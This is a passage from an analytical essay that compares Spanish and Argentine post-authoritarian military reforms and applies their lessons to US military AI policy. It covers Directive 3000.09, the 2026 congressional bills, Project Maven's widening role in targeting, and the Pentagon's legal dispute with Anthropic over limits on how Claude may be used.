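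Bruneau blames the coup on grievances including the legalisation of the Communist Party, self-government for the regions, economic trouble and "a very rapid assertion of control by civilians". The last is hard to reconcile with Serra's account, in which the joint chiefs still commanded the forces from outside the government in 1981. Civilians had changed the country quickly but had not yet taken much control of the military. The coup looks more like a reaction to democracy, and to what elected politicians did with it, than to military reform, and better equipment would not have made such officers accept a legal Communist Party.

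### NATO as a mission

After the coup, the government saw more value in giving the armed forces links and work abroad. Parliament approved entry into NATO in October 1981, and Spain joined in May 1982. Spanish officers who served at NATO headquarters saw that the most capable armies took civilian control for granted. Spanish civilians received training they could not get at home. Bruneau credits NATO with helping to produce officials able to supervise the forces.

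*«No más golpes de Estado»*, by the historian Carlos Navajas Zubeldia, quotes Jesús del Olmo, an officer who worked for Serra inside the ministry. Del Olmo remembered that the officers who first accepted the need for change were mainly those who had been abroad, most of them from the navy and the air force. His account fits the theory that foreign service changes how officers see their role, though these officers may have been more open-minded to begin with.

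Redirection requires a mission that civilians accept, and many Spaniards did not accept this one. Serra says that joining NATO broke the parties' consensus on foreign policy. His own Socialist Party voted against membership, won the election of October 1982 and froze Spain's integration into the alliance's military structure. Once in office, the Socialists changed their minds, partly because they now thought NATO was useful for civil-military relations. Bruneau thinks that European governments may also have linked NATO membership to Spain's entry into the European Community. In the referendum of March 1986, the government campaigned to stay in, and 53 per cent of voters agreed. The terms kept Spain out of the integrated military structure, banned nuclear weapons from its territory and promised a smaller American presence.

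Serra gave his Oxford lecture about six weeks before that vote, so he had a reason to present the policy as orderly and successful. Full military integration came only under the conservative government of José María Aznar, as a later defence minister, Eduardo Serra, notes in *La modernización de las Fuerzas Armadas* (2014). For most of the 1980s, NATO therefore gave Spanish officers contacts, standards and a direction more than operations. Their first real mission abroad in almost a century came in 1990, when Spain sent three ships to enforce the embargo against Iraq. The public liked the mission, and peacekeeping missions followed.

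### Authority, pay and then cuts

Narcís Serra's most important reform was a law of January 1984 that restricted the joint chiefs to an advisory role. It gave the prime minister the power to direct the armed forces and made the defence minister responsible for military policy. A new chief of the defence staff planned joint operations under the minister. Navajas Zubeldia writes that this ended a double chain of command, in which one line had led to the chiefs and the other to the minister. Serra later said that the 1980 law had left no place for civilian power.

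In June 1984 the government raised military pay, by 15.5 per cent for sergeants and up to 33.2 per cent for the most senior generals and admirals. Six months later it began to reduce the officer corps, starting with the army. Navajas Zubeldia calls these measures the carrot and the stick. The government planned to cut the number of officers and non-commissioned officers from 66,505 to 58,223. Those who left could volunteer for a "transitional reserve" and be paid as if they had stayed. Serra had persuaded the cabinet to raise pay by arguing that a government about to shrink the forces should pay the remaining members properly, which is close to Huntington's advice.

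The government also planned to cut the army from 275,000 soldiers to 195,000. Serra told officers that Spain could afford modern equipment only for a smaller force. When he took over, personnel took up 52 per cent of the defence budget, and he wanted to cut that to 40 per cent. The government moved units out of the cities to bases where they could train, and disbanded the units that existed mainly to control territory. Parliament confined military courts to strictly military matters. The government was taking away the army's domestic role while paying for an external one.

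The Basque separatist group ETA tested this policy. It was killing officers, partly to provoke the army into politics, and some commanders wanted to join the fight against it. The government refused to let them. Serra thought that sending in the army would have supported ETA's claim to be at war with the Spanish state. Navajas Zubeldia adds that deploying it would have made the forces even more political. A government that had relied only on pay and prestige to keep officers content would have found it harder to refuse them.

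Progress was slower than Bruneau implies when he writes that the defeat of the 1981 coup removed internal opposition to democracy. Officers planned another coup for 27 October 1982, the day before the election that the Socialists won. Del Olmo described resistance to change as fierce until 1985 or 1986. By Navajas Zubeldia's reckoning, military spending did not begin to fall until 1986, nine years after the first large rises. According to Bruneau, defence's share of the state budget fell from 10 per cent in 1984 to 5.5 per cent in 1993. Serra ran the ministry for nine years, a continuity that Alfonsín's government never had, and replaced the top commanders three times.

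### Does the order matter?

Argentina cut its armed forces first and found them a mission later, while Spain first spent money on them, then found them a mission, and then cut them. Officers in both countries took up arms against the government during this process, but both governments ended up in control. So neither order was enough to prevent a revolt, and neither was necessary for civilian control.

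Comparing two countries cannot show which order is better, because the governments chose under different conditions. Alfonsín could cut because Argentina's armed forces were already discredited, and he could hardly have paid them more. Spain's leaders paid because their armed forces were strong enough to stop the transition. If Spain had removed half of its generals in 1977, the army might have overthrown the government, but nobody can test this. Spain also had the prospect of joining the European Community, which made democracy more attractive to the whole country, including officers.

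In *Civilian Control of the Military in Portugal and Spain*, Olivas Osuna (2012) finds that Portugal's governments spent very little to win over the military after the 1974 revolution. Budgets fell sharply when the colonial wars ended, and pay was so poor that many left the ranks for other jobs. Governments relied instead on purges, bans on political activity and, in 1982, a constitutional reform and a defence law that put the forces under civilian authority. Portugal thus reached civilian control without first buying the military's support. But its officers had led the revolution, and for several years they were rewarded with political posts and powers that Spain's reformers never offered and that Portugal's civilians later had to take back.

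Years later, in a talk at Georgetown University, Serra said the two keys to Spain's transition were reducing the military and joining NATO, according to the student newspaper The Hoya. He thus credited restriction as well as redirection. Menem likewise gave his officers a mission while keeping Alfonsín's restrictions and making further cuts. The two countries are therefore much better evidence for adding a mission to legal limits than for replacing those limits with a mission.

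The order of reform also explains little about how well each ministry worked afterwards. By the early 1990s both countries had a civilian-led defence ministry with legal authority over budgets and policy. Officials in Spain's ministry had spent more than a decade learning the subject, and the minister stayed long enough to draw on their knowledge. In Argentina, military officers still shaped many decisions that the law had given to civilians.

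## What restriction and redirection would mean for military AI

Alfonsín in Argentina and Serra in Spain were reforming armies, but restriction and redirection could also apply to AI. Restriction would mean that the law forbids certain uses, or requires civilian approval for them, before the armed forces start to depend on them. Redirection would mean that civilians name the tasks they want AI for, such as clearing mines or intercepting missiles, and fund the testing and training those tasks need.

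This analogy does not come from Hunter, who was writing in the 1990s, or from the American politicians now arguing about military AI. At a Senate hearing in May 2026, the Democratic senator Elissa Slotkin used a different precedent, the wartime project to build the atomic bomb. She said Congress should set "left and right limits" for the new technology, according to Army Times' *Pentagon policy isn't keeping pace with autonomous weapons, senators argue* (2026).

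The analogy is weakest on who is being restrained. Alfonsín took powers away from officers who had used them to overthrow governments. American officers have not done that, and the most prominent advocate of faster military AI is Hegseth, a civilian. Most of the limits now before Congress would therefore move power from the defence secretary to the legislature rather than from soldiers to civilians.

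Hunter's main argument against restriction also applies poorly to military AI. She feared that officers with nothing to do would turn on the government, but officers who lose a piece of software still have a profession. Her warning that missions tend to grow applies much better, as does the concern about lost military strength, which still affected Argentina decades later.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

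The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It was the first major update to the 2012 original, according to Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original. Its central requirement is that commanders and operators be able to "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

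The directive sets out how the Pentagon approves weapons that choose their own targets. It does not require a person to approve every target, so the human judgement can come earlier, when a commander decides where and for how long to use a weapon. The Pentagon has never clearly defined "appropriate", which leaves a lot of room for interpretation. Tan (2026) notes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that even the term "autonomous weapon" is disputed, but would update the existing definitions rather than replace them.

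Other requirements are more concrete. Developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further instructions from the operator. Trained operators must be able to see what it is doing and switch its functions off.

Senior officials review most autonomous weapons twice. Before formal development, a weapon needs the approval of the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, it needs approval again, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. Two of the three people at each stage are civilians, so the review is a form of ministerial control. An approved weapon needs a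 new review if changes to its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings take it outside the original approval.

The directive exempts some weapons from senior review because of what they do. Autonomous weapons supervised by an operator are exempt when they defend a base, or a ship or vehicle with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks, provided they fire only at equipment, not people. Similar weapons that protect drones on operations are also exempt, as are semi-autonomous weapons and autonomous ones that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as jamming. The Pentagon has thus made autonomy easier to approve for defence than for attack, which is already a mild kind of redirection.

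Other systems fall outside the directive altogether, including cyber tools, unarmed vehicles and anything that is not a weapon system. The last exclusion matters most for the AI now in use, because software that recommends targets to a human planner is not itself a weapon.

The deputy defence secretary can also waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need", as Breaking Defense (2023) reported. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Either nobody had proposed a weapon that needed the review, or every such weapon had received a waiver. Human Rights Watch (2023) looked for evidence that any weapon had gone through the review, but an official would not comment on individual systems. The review may have discouraged the services from proposing dubious weapons, but the public cannot tell whether it has ever stopped one.

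### Why a directive binds less than a statute

Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defence secretary under President Joe Biden, approved the 2023 directive, and her successors can replace it without asking Congress. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can also waive anything in it that isn't also required by law. Changing a statute requires a vote in both chambers of Congress, and the debate is public.

Much of the Pentagon's policy on AI is weaker still. In 2021 the department issued a memo with six tenets for "responsible AI", including oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress, asked officials on ten AI projects how they were applying the memo. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that most projects had taken at least first steps. But four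 of the ten officials said their project's requirements did not match the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment.

The sample is small, some of the projects were at an early stage, and the Pentagon has more than 300 others. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said that people building these tools understood the tenets to be important. They still followed them unevenly, and she pointed out that the document was only a memo, not a department instruction. A directive carries more authority, and the GAO did not test compliance with Directive 3000.09, but its findings suggest that good intentions inside the department are not enough.

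At the same May 2026 hearing where Slotkin spoke, the Republican chair, Joni Ernst, said the Pentagon was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive was not designed for. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, agreed that the policy "absolutely needs updating". He cited more capable technology, what adversaries could now do and the lessons of the war with Iran. He expected the policy to change more often from now on.

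Ernst and Michael agreed that the directive should be updated, but they may have wanted different changes. Ernst worried that policy was lagging behind the weapons. On 5 June President Trump told the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI and to produce a new version of the directive within 90 days. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to ask Hegseth how he would protect American and allied troops if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced human judgement.

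The directive lets the Pentagon field weapons that attack without further human action, provided that the required officials have approved them. A defence official said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator had always been "in the loop" when the forces used autonomy, but the directive does not require this.

The 90 days ran out in early September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December 2026, so the 2023 text is probably still in force. The episode still shows how vulnerable a directive is, since the president could order a rewrite with a single memorandum.

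The best argument for leaving the rules in a directive is that AI changes quickly. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology could be out of date six months later. That is a good reason to keep test methods and technical standards out of legislation, but not to keep out a rule that a human must decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, because a better model does not make that rule obsolete.

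### What the 2026 bills would forbid and require

Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, introduced in March, comes closest to putting restriction first. According to MeriTalk, it would forbid the Pentagon to use AI to authorise a nuclear launch and bar autonomous systems from carrying out lethal strikes without human authorisation. The bill's effect depends heavily on what counts as authorisation. If a person must approve each strike, the bill would prohibit drones from attacking after they lose contact with their operators, a capability the Pentagon wants. If launching a drone counts as approval, the bill would change much less. Interceptors that shoot down missiles would probably be unaffected, since destroying a missile is not a lethal strike in the ordinary sense.

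The Secure and Accountable Military AI Act, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on 2 June, covers more uses and relies more on permission. It would restrict AI in nuclear weapons, domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and require senior Pentagon officials to approve certain "high-consequence actions" involving AI. Gillibrand would also ban AI from nuclear targeting. This goes further than a ban on AI launch decisions, under which a president could personally decide to launch but still choose from targets that software had selected.

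Senator Adam Schiff's Human Authority in Lethal Operations (HALO) Act is mostly about who is accountable for an attack. A designated human commander would keep ultimate authority over any use of force by autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons that use AI. The Pentagon would have to keep records of how it selected targets, so that others could review an attack afterwards. It would also have to review these weapons before developing or fielding them, and again after significant changes to their AI.

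The HALO Act would also write some existing policy limits into law, such as a ban on using AI to profile people solely for constitutionally protected activities. The limits would still apply when the Pentagon gives logistics or intelligence support to other federal agencies. Without such a clause, the armed forces could use AI on behalf of a police agency in ways they are barred from using it themselves. The act would also protect whistleblowers, which is useful because outsiders can rarely see when the technology is misused.

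In the House, Representatives Barrett, Beyer and Jacobs have proposed their own bill, the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act. Standalone bills like these seldom become law. Their sponsors have a better chance of adding the provisions to the annual defence authorisation bill, and some have already done so in the Senate.

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version of that bill in June. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, credit the bill's rules on autonomous weapons to Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator and former Navy combat pilot. But according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the text largely follows a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, with substantial parts of another by Kelly and Representative Suhas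 Subramanyam. The committee's Republican majority accepted the rules into the draft. Kelly then voted against the whole authorisation bill because of its cost and Trump's conduct of the war with Iran.

The committee's text would turn the directive's review process into law and specify what human judgement requires. A person must be able to supervise the weapon, intervene and stop it. The weapon must have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, send its controllers adequate data and record how it selected its targets. The text would also ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, and set up a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer say that Kelly's provision would effectively override the rewrite Trump ordered.

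The same text urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies and largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons, so it is closer to redirection within legal limits than to putting restriction first. A drone that has lost contact cannot send data to its controllers or obey an order to stop, so a strict reading of those limits would still cause problems for one of the capabilities the Pentagon most wants. Pentagon lawyers would presumably look for a looser reading.

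Critics also point to omissions in the Senate text. It does not include Gillibrand's ban on AI in nuclear targeting, and it is less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals. NOTUS reports that it would forbid using AI to plan attacks unless people exercise appropriate judgement, but that it does not define appropriate judgement. The list of controls on weapons does not settle this, because the ability to switch off a weapon does not govern a planner's decision to accept a recommended target. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, likewise think that the proposals in Congress leave important gaps in the protection of civilians.

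The House Armed Services Committee addressed planning more directly. Its bill would make the Pentagon write guidelines for AI that supports, recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions about the use of force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The guidelines would cover operational planning, target development and the choice of weapons. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change". He said planning normally involves many people with different expertise who check one another, whereas nobody can really see how an AI system reached its plan.

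Of these proposals, the House provision seems the most important for the AI the armed forces use now. The Senate's rules on autonomous weapons deal mainly with machines that may become common in a few years, while planners used decision-support software throughout the war with Iran. But the House provision is weak in one respect, because it tells the Pentagon to write the guidelines and leaves their content up to it. William Bender, a retired Air Force general, supports legislative oversight of these tools but warns that the hard part will be loosening the restrictions in time as the software improves.

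### Where the legislation stands

None of this was law by early December 2026. The House passed its authorisation bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. A Senate vote to begin debate had failed on 14 July, and the chamber has not taken up the bill since. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that staff from the two committees were negotiating a compromise in November, and that both bills expire if Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027. The contents were still in dispute in the first week of December, when twelve senators were asking for provisions on defence cooperation with Israel to be removed, according to Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*.

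Failure might not hurt supporters of restriction much. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Reed, who co-wrote the text that the Senate committee adopted, is in line to chair that committee. He could bring back the text next year, perhaps in a stricter version, although Trump could veto it. But a compromise that Republicans vote for this winter might be safer from repeal than a tougher law that only Democrats support. Argentina's defence law has lasted, and it passed only once Alfonsín's party needed opposition votes.

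### Steering AI towards named tasks

At the hearing in May, Michael also said the Pentagon wants autonomy for uses such as finding and clearing mines and stopping Chinese hypersonic missiles with space-based interceptors. He added that different uses carry different risks and that policy should reflect this. Supporters of redirection could accept that as a starting point, because testers know what to measure when a system has a named task.

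Mine clearance is a good example. The purpose is narrow, few civilians would object to it, and testers can bury dummy mines and count how many the machine misses. The danger of failure is also clear, since anyone who follows the machine may step on a mine it missed. Soldiers therefore need training in how far to trust it.

Missile defence is a harder case because an interceptor may have only seconds to act, so requiring a person to approve each shot could defeat its purpose. The directive exempts supervised defence of bases and crewed ships from senior review. Space-based interceptors that protect a whole country fit that exemption less easily, and an error could be far more serious if one hit a satellite or a harmless rocket.

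An army that adopts AI for logistics, which looks like the safest choice, can still adopt it for more dangerous tasks. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that US Army guidance from October 2026 calls for autonomous resupply boats and breaching systems by fiscal 2028, and that the same list includes autonomous artillery-type "fires" and combat vehicles. Spain's reformers funded an external role for the army and also took away its domestic one. Similarly, a list of approved tasks for AI would redirect the armed forces only if it came with limits on tasks that are not on the list.

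The Pentagon's effort to counter hostile drones is the closest current example of a defined defensive mission with resources attached. Unauthorised drones have been flying over American bases, some reportedly in coordinated swarms. The Senate appropriators' draft for fiscal 2027 would give the responsible task force $2 billion, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Hegseth signed a memo on 28 September to speed up approvals for counter-drone equipment, whether or not it uses AI.

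ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that, under the memo, delivering a counter-drone system counts as success only if operators can use it lawfully and safely, with the right training and permissions. This is close to what a supporter of redirection would ask for. The memo does not change the existing rules on using such systems in operations.

Other parts of the memo weaken the checks. Lawyers should finish reviewing a weapon within ten days of receiving the necessary information. If tests point to low or manageable risk, officials are to give interim approval while the longer paperwork continues. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force. Under a corrected version from November, officials are to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently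 unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

Some of this is sensible. Repeating a safety review that another service has already done protects nobody, and a base without defences is also unsafe. But an official who refuses approval must justify the refusal to a body whose job is to get the equipment into use, which will push doubtful cases towards approval. Even a narrow, popular mission may give its supporters a reason to relax the testing that was supposed to come with it.

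Hegseth's plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command, announced in September 2026, is much broader. A team called Project Agincourt is to have the command running by October 2027. The command's approved mission is to lead the department in autonomous warfare and to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" (quoted in Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

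Peacekeeping in Argentina and NATO in Spain gave officers a defined task and, by implication, marked out what they should leave alone. The new command's mission is a mission in the bureaucratic sense, but it does little of this, because it is defined by a technology and the goal of having more of it. A civilian overseer could find out whether the command was moving too slowly, but would struggle to show that it had gone beyond its task.

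The Senate committee's bill would create a similar command by law, with its own budget line, career fields and authority to run operational tests. This would at least let Congress define the mission, and the Senate's version of the command would have more limited purchasing powers. Support for including the command in the final bill looked tenuous in early December, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. The president can still create a combatant command without new legislation if he notifies Congress within 60 days, though its four-star commander would need Senate confirmation. According to the Project Agincourt memo, the secretary can also delegate the authorities he already has if Congress does not act.

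### Is reliability enough?

Many people who work on military AI think the purpose of regulation is to make the technology reliable for the soldiers who use it. Michael Horowitz, whom the Pentagon asked to update the directive in 2022, is fairly relaxed about another rewrite. He told NOTUS that the current text was written to adapt to new technology and that he trusts the armed forces to put reliability first. On this view, soldiers' interests largely match the public's, because soldiers want weapons that work.

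The leaders of Project Agincourt make a similar promise. They will use results from competitions, exercises and combat to decide which systems to expand and which to cut, and commanders must be able to use a system in combat before anyone calls it ready, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. If they keep to this, they will probably find many faults that a review on paper would miss. But if a weapon attacks the wrong people, that should be discovered before combat, and a commander who needs the weapon is not the most impartial judge of it.

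The argument from reliability is strongest where a failure hurts the user, since armed forces will not long keep a drone that turns on its own side. It is weaker where the victims are foreign civilians, whose deaths may go unnoticed or uncounted, and it fails for domestic surveillance, where a more reliable tool would be more dangerous. Horowitz does not rely on this argument alone, and thinks Congress could make a difference if it required by law that humans make the decision to use force.

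The Pentagon's own ethical principles for AI, which the directive repeats, contain a better standard. Under the heading "reliable", they call for each AI capability to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and for testing within those uses throughout its life. By this definition, a system is reliable only for a particular task, and if the task changes, the earlier tests are no longer enough to show that it is reliable.

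### Project Maven

Project Maven shows what happens when the task changes and no rule requires anyone to reconsider. Its first task, in 2017, was to mark people and objects in drone video, and few tasks would have been better candidates for redirection. The task was specific, testers could compare the results with a human analyst's, and the software did not choose whom to attack.

The Pentagon then widened Maven's task step by step. Each step was probably reasonable by itself, but together they took Maven from describing camera footage to helping commanders choose and strike targets in Iran.

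This resembles the growth of missions that Hunter warned about in Latin America, but it was less visible. An army that takes on a new role at home has to move troops, which people notice. Maven took on new roles through data feeds, updates and user accounts, which are much harder for a legislator or a journalist to see.

On the first day of the war with Iran, an American missile hit a girls' school near a military base, killing 175 people, most of them young girls. According to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, the technology scholar Kevin Baker thinks Maven targeted the school because of outdated information. The building had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound, but no longer was by 2016. Baker blames the people who failed to update the database and those who built a system fast enough to make the error deadly. Some speculated that Anthropic's model Claude was also involved,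 but Baker thinks Maven and the officials behind it were much more responsible.

Baker's account is one scholar's argument, not an official finding, although NOTUS also attributes the strike to reportedly outdated data. If he is right, the software may have worked as its designers intended. A test of how well it recognised vehicles in drone video would not have revealed the problem. Requiring a human to authorise each strike would not have been enough by itself either, because a person can approve a target in good faith based on a ten-year-old record.

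Directive 3000.09 requires a new senior review when an approved weapon gets a substantially different mission or set of targets. That rule might have helped, but it does not apply to Maven, which is not a weapon. The HALO Act would cover weapons too, and it would require new reviews when their AI changes significantly. This could miss unchanged software put to a new use.

Congress could combine the directive's rule with the scope of the House provision. The Pentagon would then have to define what a decision-support system is for, test it for that purpose, and get new approval before using it for something closer to the use of force. It would need approval to move a system from video analysis to target recommendations, but not to budgeting. Reviewers would also have to check the data behind the recommendations, including when someone last confirmed that a building recommended as a target was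 still a military one.

Such a rule would slow some useful changes, and commanders would complain, with some justice, that operational units often find the best uses for software themselves. It would also be hard to enforce in borderline cases, because a database of fuel deliveries can be combined with a map to find targets. But the Pentagon took years to turn Maven from an aid for analysts into a targeting system, so there was time for several reviews.

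## The case for executive discretion, and the dispute over supplier limits

A rule that made the Pentagon seek new approval before giving Maven a more dangerous task would sometimes stop a defence secretary from doing something lawful. Supporters of executive discretion think such a rule would be a mistake. They argue that civilians already control what the armed forces do with AI, because voters elect the president, who appoints a civilian secretary with the Senate's consent. Further limits, they say, would take decisions away from the officials whom voters can hold responsible.

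President Trump and Hegseth made this argument in February 2026, when the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude without restrictions. Judge Rita Lin quotes their posts in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Trump wrote that the decision on how to fight "belongs to YOUR COMMANDER-IN-CHIEF and the tremendous leaders I appoint". Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives", would determine the destiny of the armed forces.

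The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, makes a more measured case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that courts may review national security decisions and that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. He objects to a supplier that sells the armed forces a system they rely on but "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

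Supporters add that the law already sets limits. The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. The department still fought a contractual ban on these uses because someone would have to decide whether a particular operation fell under the ban, and it did not want to argue about that with a supplier in the middle of a war.

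The theory of civil-military relations gives this position some support. If civilians should stay in charge when officers know more about fighting, they should presumably also stay in charge when engineers know more about software. But military law requires officers to obey lawful orders, while a company is bound only by its contracts and can decline to sign them.

### The January strategy and the all-lawful-uses clause

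Hegseth had already turned this view into purchasing policy. His AI strategy of 9 January 2026, which also created the Barrier Removal Board, has a subsection on responsible AI subtitled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". In it, he directed officials to write "any lawful use" into every department contract for AI services.

An AI company normally sells access to its model under a usage policy, a list of things that customers agree not to do with it. An all-lawful-uses clause replaces that list and lets the government use the model for anything the law permits, including uses that neither side foresaw when they signed. The clause only grants permission, so a model trained to refuse certain requests may still refuse them.

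The clause has practical advantages when the armed forces keep finding new uses for software. Without it, officials would have to check each new use against every supplier's terms, which may differ and change. Its weakness is that the executive writes some of the rules on what is permitted, as Trump's order to rewrite Directive 3000.09 showed.

The strategy's urgency comes from competition with other states. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, describe how rivals' plans for "intelligentized warfare" push American forces to adopt AI faster, and warn that this pressure can limit evaluation and debate. Competition is a good reason to buy quickly but a weaker reason to insist on this clause, since a supplier could deliver its latest model within the strategy's 30 days and still exclude a few uses.

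By May 2026, AI companies normally had to accept the clause, or something close to it, to get onto the Pentagon's classified networks. The eight companies whose AI the Pentagon cleared that month agreed to "lawful operational use". Anthropic was not among them, although in 2024 it had said it was the first company to put frontier models, the most advanced kind, on classified government networks.

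### From contract to designation

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work with looser terms than the commercial product. Those terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security problem at the time. One of its agencies gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the department awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that three other American AI companies received contracts with the same ceiling.

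The dispute began that autumn, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses", a clause it went on to demand from every supplier in its January strategy. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions and kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent three months trading emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

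Anthropic defended its two exceptions on different grounds. It said current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and would endanger troops and civilians. It also argued that AI makes possible forms of mass domestic surveillance that existing law was not written to address and that violate fundamental rights. A supplier has expertise on the reliability of its models, and a better model could remove that objection. The objection to surveillance is mainly a judgement about what the law should be, on which a software company has no special standing.

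On 24 February 2026, Hegseth met Amodei. According to an Anthropic executive, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

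Lin later found these threats inconsistent, since one treats the company as dangerous and the other treats it as essential. They are not quite contradictory, because the armed forces can depend on a supplier they distrust. But if Hegseth really feared sabotage, it would have made little sense to force the company to provide the software.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He said he understood that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give it the access it wanted. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation and barred any company doing business with the military from dealing commercially with Anthropic. The government later conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's order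 to contractors.

Hegseth made the formal designations on 3 March, under two different statutes. Officials normally reserve the label for companies tied to foreign adversaries. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from its systems within 180 days. Michael had written the four-page risk analysis while he was also the department's negotiator. The day after the designations, he emailed Amodei a contract draft with the words "I think we are very close here".

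That email is hard to reconcile with a belief that Anthropic was a hostile party. The Pentagon also kept using Claude to support its operations in the war with Iran, which began within days of the break, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). This continued use is weaker evidence of insincerity than the email, because armed forces cannot always replace a tool at the start of a war.

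### One designation falls

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Congress requires challenges under one of the statutes to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that the challenges to Trump's order, Hegseth's order to contractors and the other designation went to Lin's trial court in San Francisco. Lin temporarily blocked all three measures on 26 March. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation it was reviewing. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains vital technology during a war.

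Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. She was applying section 3252 of the law governing the armed forces, which lets the secretary exclude a supplier because of the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. Congress passed the section in the 2011 defence authorisation act out of concern about counterfeit parts and malicious code. Lin held that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms, however stubbornly.

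She also found that the department had skipped the law's safeguards. Its own regulations called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael had written it instead. The statute requires the secretary to decide that "less intrusive measures" are not reasonably available, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered them. The department could simply have stopped buying Claude, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

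Lin also held that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, which violated the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair hearing. She rejected a claim that Trump had exceeded his powers. Her ruling permanently blocked the section 3252 designation and Hegseth's order to contractors, but left the Pentagon free to choose its AI suppliers.

### The other stands

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). That designation was made under section 4713 of the procurement code, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The section covers the danger that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add functions to it, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation in order, for example, to deny or disrupt its use. Judge Gregory Katsas,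 joined by Judge Neomi Rao, ruled that the department had "ample support" for excluding Claude.

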